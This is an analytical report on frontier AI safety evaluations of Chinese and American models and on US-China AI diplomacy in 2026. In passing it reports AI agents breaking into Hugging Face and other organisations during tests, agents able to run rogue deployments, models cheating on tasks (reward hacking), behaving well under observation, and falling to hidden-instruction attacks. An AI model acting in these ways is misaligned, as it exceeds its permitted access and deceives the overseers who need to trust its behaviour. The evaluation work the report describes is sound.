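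Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company reported no results on hacking ability, safeguards, or agent security (how well a model resists attackers who try to take over its task). Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained for.

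Z.ai has less legal reason to publish. The heavier duties in California's frontier law apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. If that revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it will pass the threshold in 2028.

DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its own models for frontier risks without releasing the results. Such tests could help its engineers, but without the results, customers, regulators and other researchers can't check whether the company looked for the right dangers or acted on what it found.

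DeepSeek has since become more open. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the payment in advance. These terms help protect against a friendly report, although a company that wants more commissions still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August, so the assessment probably came out about three months after the model. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind.

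A few American companies have given outsiders deeper access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. No Chinese company took part. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

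Several other Chinese developers changed their behaviour in the second half of 2026:

- **Z.ai** announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August before making the weights public. Concordia AI called this a staged release.
- **ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department by mid-October.
- **Moonshot AI** had curbed help with offensive hacking in its Kimi models by late October.

All three changes came after Xi's speech in July, but they also came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and around the time the EU gained the power to enforce its frontier rules. China also introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn. The timing fits Chinese companies responding to their leaders, but it fits several other explanations equally well. A safety department is also weak evidence until it has delayed or changed a product.

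### How Concordia scores risk

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to compare models from 15 developers in China, the United States and elsewhere. It covers hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that the platform first gives each model two scores in each area. The capability score comes from tests of what the model knows and can do, such as finding errors in a laboratory procedure. The safety score comes from tests of how the model behaves, such as how often it refuses a harmful request.

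Concordia's Risk Index rises with a model's capability and falls with its safety. Suppose two models each refuse 70% of dangerous biology questions. If one can provide only what is in a school textbook and the other can correct an expert's laboratory work, the second gets a higher index. A developer's index will therefore rise if its models become more capable while its safeguards stay the same.

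Concordia's loss-of-control scores are based partly on a test of honesty, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions. The test is reasonable as an early warning, but a model could lie about small things and still be unable to escape, so these scores are harder to interpret than those for hacking.

In the first report, on the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index reached so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control, where the score for xAI's Grok rose sharply. The score for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply in biology. American models had the best scores, but the trends did not divide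 neatly by country.

According to Concordia AI's summary of the report for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. If companies were responding to Chinese officials' talk of controllability, one would expect safety against loss of control to improve, though the summary describes frontier models in general, not just Chinese ones.

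In Concordia's July 2026 results, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched version 2.0 of its platform that month, so some of the rise could come from changes in how it measures risk. Concordia also has a possible conflict of interest because it now earns money from DeepSeek, one of the developers it scores. The conflict is less of a problem for results that outsiders can repeat with public benchmarks.

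### What government testers found

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models at public expense. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. GLM-5.2 came closer in June 2026, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

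CAISI also tested how GLM-5.2 responds to dangerous requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack on software step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. GLM-5.2 did well on agent security, where no publicly known attack took over its tasks.

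In July 2026 the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome, and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

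| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score on ExploitBench** | 24% | 32% | 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, in CAISI's earlier report |
| **Average progress through the network attack** | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| **Complete attacks in ten attempts** | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. In ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on a target, which the best American models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, Kimi K3 carried out a whole network attack by itself, which only four publicly released closed models had done before, and days later anyone could download it.

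The British institute estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. The institute considers the second figure weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

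At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model is weaker, so more attempts might not help with the hardest steps, but its low price would let an attacker try many poorly protected targets.

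### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has also found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 open coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes, according to Concordia AI.

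CAICT is a state body, yet it published these unflattering numbers about leading Chinese companies. But it kept most of its results anonymous, as ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, points out. So customers can't use those results to choose a safer model, and developers with bad scores suffer little embarrassment.

CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. The programme covers AI phones, coding models and the security of development platforms, among other things.

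CAICT's report says that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In one joint test, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found "sensitive" content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and called this a new content security risk. Concordia was surprised that the report didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president had publicly warned about them.

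### Why open weights complicate the comparison

Developers of closed models can train them to refuse harmful requests, add separate filters that check questions and answers, and close the accounts of suspicious customers they detect. Of these protections, only the training comes with a downloaded open-weight model, and users can undo much of it.

CAISI's safeguard tests reflect this difference. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. It did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, which may have additional protection, so the results compare services that include filters with a model run on its own.

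This is fair if the question is what a criminal could do, because a criminal can download the bare model. CAISI's results even understate the danger, since CAISI left GLM-5.2's own safeguards in place. Finding out which company tried harder would require testing Z.ai's service, or comparing GLM-5.2 with an American model whose weights are also public.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes that second comparison possible. Gray Swan, an American AI safety company, launched it in December 2026 and says it pays for the tests itself. In some tests, attackers hid instructions in material that the model had to read. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from the American company Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot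 were also among the worst for "reward hacking", or cheating on a task to get a good score.

Openness therefore explains only part of what looks like a Chinese safety problem, because closed American models also differ a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, but xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind on safety.

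### Whether open release helps defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as good for cybersecurity. It wrote that an open world "cannot have only open attack surfaces" and "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It offered to let maintainers of open-source software use a GLM model to look for bugs in their code.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack on it by OpenAI's agents, the leading American models refused to help because of their guardrails, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model. Open models also let hospitals or banks examine an attack without sending private data to an outside company. The British institute lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights.

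But attackers get the same model, and much depends on how fast defenders can act. The maintainers of a popular web server might fix a flaw within days, but a small hospital might run the old version for years, during which anyone with the model could find and use the flaw. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Staged release is a partial answer, because software maintainers and security companies that get a model several months before everyone else can fix many of the flaws it would find. Developers of closed models can also give trusted defenders versions that refuse less, which would have helped Hugging Face without putting the weights online. The case for openness is therefore fairly strong for models with modest hacking skills, and for stronger ones after a substantial delay, but weak for immediate release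 of the most capable models.

Z.ai's argument about a shield is weaker still for biological weapons, a risk it doesn't cover. Nobody can update the human immune system the way a programmer can fix a flaw in a web server and send the new version to every user in an afternoon.

### What a weak score can't show

Chinese companies have reasons to release weights regardless of how much they care about safety. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. With open weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines. An American developer with more chips can keep its model closed and still serve its customers.

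Open release is also useful to the Chinese government. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. A developer that releases its weights is following a strategy Beijing supports, so its bad safety scores partly reflect a government decision.

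Z.ai also has less money than Google or Microsoft. It can't match their safety research, and it may reasonably spend most of what it has on catching up. That is a better excuse for weak safeguards than for not publishing test results. CAISI's test of malicious hacking requests contained 30 questions, and a company that can train one of the world's best open models can afford to run a test of that size and publish a summary of the results.

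Good scores also call for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This particularly matters for loss of control, because a model that might escape human control is also most likely to behave well under observation.

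## How governments responded to the incidents and calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three other organisations during tests. OpenAI then paused some of its training. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories and that companies, and eventually countries, coordinate the pace of development.

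Neither the Chinese nor the US government agreed to slow down. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to this call for restraint by complaining about fearmongering. Trump accepted voluntary safeguards in September and by November was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi. These responses don't fit an exchange of roles, in which Beijing would have welcomed the call and Washington would have refused any safeguard.

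### Washington

Trump's first reaction was hostile. On 13 September he warned against slowing down and complained of "negative forces" that predicted things he said wouldn't happen, though he was not against some guardrails, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. A day later he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third attack in three days on calls for safety regulation.

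Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, he said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that critics of AI were helping people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

Trump made two arguments that lead to different policies. The first was that the danger isn't real, which would leave no reason for safeguards. The second was that regulation would let China overtake the United States. That is an objection to rules that bind only Americans, so a president who holds it could accept rules that bind both countries. His later remarks about guardrails fit the second argument much better.

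Competition with China also pushed American policy towards open-source models. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States needed to develop more of them to counter Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If American companies follow his advice with their most capable models, they will not be able to recall those models after release.

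On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to internal safety controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers a board committee.

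The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor just before a difficult launch would be breaking a promise to the president but not the law. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits by law from 2028. The administration hosted the signing at the White House, so it did not oppose every safeguard, but it wanted companies to police themselves.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, but the official start may be later.

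Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest list of members. Clayton's three vice-chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. Vice President Vance is also a member. The force's subjects reportedly include biological threats, the water supply, energy and emergency services.

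The White House has released little about the force, so most of what outsiders know comes from press accounts of its charter. According to those accounts, the force is to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. This would restore a federal reporting duty, but unlike the one in Biden's revoked order, it would apply only when something had gone wrong.

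Under the same charter, the report is also meant to cover the harm that excessive regulation could do, so it could recommend very little. Clayton has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both can examine and penalise firms, and similar powers over AI companies would go far beyond the accord. But he also said he expects the arrangements for AI to develop through dialogue.

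Two House Democrats were sceptical. Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, said the force lacked a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity.

In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the dangers of AI were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he didn't make clear what level of safeguard he had in mind.

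In the same interview he said that China "has no guardrails". This is wrong as a general statement, because Chinese regulators have kept chatbots off the market. Chinese law doesn't require tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons, but American federal law doesn't either.

After his trip to China later that month, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he would not accept rules that could "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His language changed from "hoax" to "moderate regulations" in the ten weeks between September and November, but the administration announced no binding rule for frontier developers in that time.

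### Beijing

Amodei's essay combined a warning about AI with a plan for competing with China. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips. One of his stated goals was to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports.

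The foreign ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American companies, after spending years narrowing the gap with them.

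The terms of a slowdown mattered because they affected how far China would trail the United States. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones, which is within the British institute's estimate for hacking skills. If only American developers stopped work for three months, the gap would shrink to three months, but if developers in both countries stopped, it would stay at six. If both stopped and the United States also tightened its chip controls, the gap would probably grow. Amodei was proposing something close to this last option, so even a Chinese official who fully believed that AI could escape human control might have turned it down.

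The reply is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the danger, and stronger evidence of what it will give up to reduce it. A government that put frontier safety first could have made a counter-offer, such as admitting evaluators to Chinese laboratories if Washington relaxed its chip controls. There is no sign that Beijing made this offer or proposed slowing down on other terms it preferred.

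The two sides were much closer on the risks themselves. In the same week as the ministry's reply, China published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which cites a model that broke out of its test environment. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese regulators had shifted their attention this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.

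One day after the ministry's complaint, on 15 September, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was a growing need for cooperation and that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. The two statements are compatible because Beijing wanted to discuss the dangers with Washington but did not want an American company deciding how fast China could move.

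Su thinks the Chinese government's central control over infrastructure and business may put it in a better position than the United States to handle an actual disaster. That seems plausible for a system running in a Chinese data centre, which officials could order shut down. That control would help much less with an open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded. Wang cautioned that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control.

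### The talks from May to September

The US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI before any of this happened. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already mentioned the agreement, and The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* treats Guo's statement as confirmation.

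Guo spoke about developing AI, governing it and making it serve human progress, but he named no danger in his published remarks. Soon afterwards, the *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The dialogue therefore can't count as a response to the July incidents, although the incidents gave its participants more to discuss.

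Washington took the next step on 20 September, when Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. The proposal came from an administration that had called fears about AI a hoax six days earlier, whereas a strict version of the role-reversal claim would predict that it came from China.

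Engineers at a Chinese power company might find an AI agent probing their network and trace it to an American data centre. Neither they nor the officials they called would be able to tell whether it was an American attack or a test that had got out of hand, like the one that reached Hugging Face. A quick and believable message from Washington through a channel of this kind could stop those officials from retaliating.

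Xi arrived in Washington that week for a three-day summit. On the morning of the main talks, Trump posted that superintelligence would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards and human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). According to the Chinese summary of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

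The White House published its own list of results late on 25 September. It included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but Reuters reported that China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

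Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out a larger gap, which was that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It was unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, an American company whose models people use worldwide. If each government decides for itself what to report, it can keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass it most.

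The September summit met the lower standard that Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had set beforehand. She thought that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two leaders only needed to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries, which would give their officials room to work.

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods was a more substantial aim than anything in the September announcements, because testing before release is central to frontier safety.

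The incident channel was not yet operating. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This can work when the officials know each other and have time, but it is poorly suited to an AI agent that spreads through several companies outside working hours.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department also tightened its restrictions on chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

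Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Washington the next day, he said the technology "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had said what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

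Bessent described a more definite result the same day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The two halves of that sentence describe different rules. If a drone picked out a single vehicle and fired on it, the first half would require a person to take part in the decision, but the second might not, because one strike on one vehicle is hardly a major military action. The difference matters in practice because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

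Beijing published something much vaguer. According to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more "to guard against safety risks" and keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which also reported that there was no major breakthrough.

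No written statement from the talks includes the military promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen, the two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin signed a written declaration, but it was about nuclear war. Chinese state media later reported Trump's remarks about joint safeguards as his view, not as a Chinese commitment.

The claims about these meetings are therefore not equally reliable:

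| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on AI** | Bessent in May; White House list of results in September | Foreign ministry, 19 May | Both governments confirm it |
| **Channel for AI incidents** | American proposal; White House list of results in September | Government announcement, 26 September | Both confirm it, but it was not operating in mid-November |
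| **Exchange of testing methods** | Bessent "expected" it on 10 November | No such promise in the Global Times report | An American aim |
| **"Minimum" or "joint" guardrails** | Trump, in an interview and at a press conference | A general promise of more cooperation on AI | Nobody has defined them |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** | Bessent, on television | Absent from the written statements | One American official's description |

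The most reliable items are about holding talks. For the items that would restrict what a government or a company may do, the only sources are Trump and Bessent. Beijing has never acknowledged those promises, which makes them easy to abandon, though Trump and Bessent may be describing the conversation accurately and Beijing may simply prefer not to publish details.

### "Globalist regulation" and human control

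Trump told the other APEC leaders on the day he met Xi that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders, and anyone who read only what they said that day could easily conclude that they had traded places.

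Trump's and Xi's positions were closer than that. Trump spoke against global rules within hours of telling NBC that he favoured minimum guardrails with China. These views were compatible because a deal between two presidents gives neither the UN nor anyone else authority over American companies. Xi's call for human control required no concessions from China. He named no test that a model would have to pass and no kind of system that Chinese companies should not build.

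The private deal is also hard to reconcile with China's other statements. On 16 November the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. A guardrail that Trump and Xi negotiate by themselves would leave out nearly all the developing countries Xi had promised to give a greater voice.

Beijing treated Trump much more warmly than Amodei, although both men favoured restricting chip sales to China and wanted to cooperate with it on safety. Beijing lectured Amodei about fearmongering, while Xi hugged Trump at the airport days after the Trump administration had tightened the chip restrictions.

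Trump, unlike Amodei, did not want development to slow down, and he can change the chip rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called him "Xi's best option" because Beijing hopes he will restrain the officials who want more controls. Beijing may therefore have been warm about joint safeguards more because of chips than because of safety.

Washington also mixed safety and rivalry. When Bessent announced the military promise, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were behind AI-based attacks. He thought the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which makes every new danger a reason to move faster. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, described the American approach as managing risks together while keeping the technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum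 in ties* (2026).

### Britain and the European Union

The EU treated the incidents as a legal matter. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, and the companies had to answer, which made its response very different from both Trump's guardrails and Xi's calls for cooperation.

Britain had no comparable law. By publishing the AI Security Institute's letter about loss of control, Prime Minister Burnham acknowledged the danger more plainly than Trump or Xi had, but he could only ask developers to act on it.

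British ministers also sided with the United States in the technology contest. On 15 November the United States announced that the UK and eight other partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, a promise to protect the supply chains behind AI. The signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and against attacks on ports, energy and computer networks. Mao Ning made her remark about exclusive groupings in response to a question about the declaration.

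The declaration could help frontier safety a little, because a thief can remove any safeguards from stolen model weights. But it is mainly about control of the technology and is meant to keep it out of the wrong hands. Within about two weeks, Britain signed the declaration and published a warning that even the people meant to have the technology might not be able to control it.

### The G20 in Miami

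Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at a golf resort near Miami that Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Britain will also attend, and details of Burnham's proposed AI standards are due before the summit.

Trump and Xi will have to divide their time between AI and the trade dispute. They still need to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide the future of a trade truce that expires in January. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by July the United States had already pared down the wider G20 agenda and was treating the summit largely as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting. That could leave the two leaders more time to define their AI guardrails, or to discuss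 trade issues such as soybeans and chips.

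## How analysts explain the change

Chinese officials talk about AI safety more than they did in 2023, and for most of 2025 American officials talked about it less. Analysts have offered four main explanations. Some think Chinese scientists and officials have become more worried about severe risks. Others think Beijing talks about safety to win influence abroad, and others that it does so to tighten the party's control over information. The fourth explanation is that China's position hardly changed and only looks different because Washington's changed.

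### Growing concern

Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment both think Chinese concern about AI risks is largely genuine. According to CNA, Tse said in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open models in that year's edition of TC260's framework.

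The dates support them, because Chinese scientists and officials were warning about AI before the Paris summit and so can't have been responding to it. Chinese leaders had promised "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and sovereign control of the technology. But the influential computer scientist Gao Wen was already writing and lecturing about catastrophic risks in 2021, when the science ministry's experts published their ethical norms. AI Safety in China reported that in early 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called AI a possible "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore, and warned against accelerating without brakes.

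Beijing's concern about AI safety may also have grown because it felt more confident in Chinese AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe a pattern in which the party relaxes control over technology when it feels behind and reasserts it when it feels strong. Xiaomeng Lu's remarks in the DigiChina collection fit this pattern, because she links Beijing's new interest in safety to Chinese models approaching the frontier. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Chinese officials drafted a cybercrime law that would make companies monitor their models and prevent their use for writing malicious code, according to NDTV.

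Some Chinese experts want to go much further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development of AI systems that pose an existential risk. A report for the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include stopping dangerous experiments.

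The strongest objection is that such people may have little influence. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of that conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss AI safety. Geopolitechs likewise sees an intense debate among Chinese academics with limited effect on policy. By Concordia's count, only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026.

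If concern about frontier risk is the main cause, China should eventually make real sacrifices to reduce it, even when no foreigners are watching. The host of The Cognitive Revolution thought it already had. Introducing *Chinese AI*, an interview with Tse, he asked why a country racing to AGI above all else would turn down Nvidia's H20 chips. But Beijing could instead have refused the chips to create demand for Chinese ones.

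### Where CAICT puts loss of control

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has stated more precisely than most Chinese bodies how much loss of control matters to it. In a 58-page report from November 2025, it proposed ranking risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. The results, as Concordia AI summarised them, were:

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasons |
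|---|---|---|
| **High** | Serious problems already present in current systems (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
| **Medium** | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly mild, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| **Medium-low** | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| **Low** | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Little harm so far |

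Ranking a chatbot leak above loss of control may seem odd to a reader who thinks loss of control could kill millions of people. Suppose a leak has a 90% chance of happening in a given year and would harm 10,000 people, while loss of control has a 0.1% chance and would harm 100 million. The expected number of victims is 9,000 for the leak and 100,000 for loss of control. To rank the leak higher, one has to believe that disaster is much less likely than that, or give less weight to dangers from technology that doesn't exist yet. CAICT openly gives such dangers less weight by counting technological maturity as a separate factor.

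CAICT gave a medium-low ranking but still asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It published the ranking before Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. TC260 has since described similar behaviour as already happening, and a new ranking might be different.

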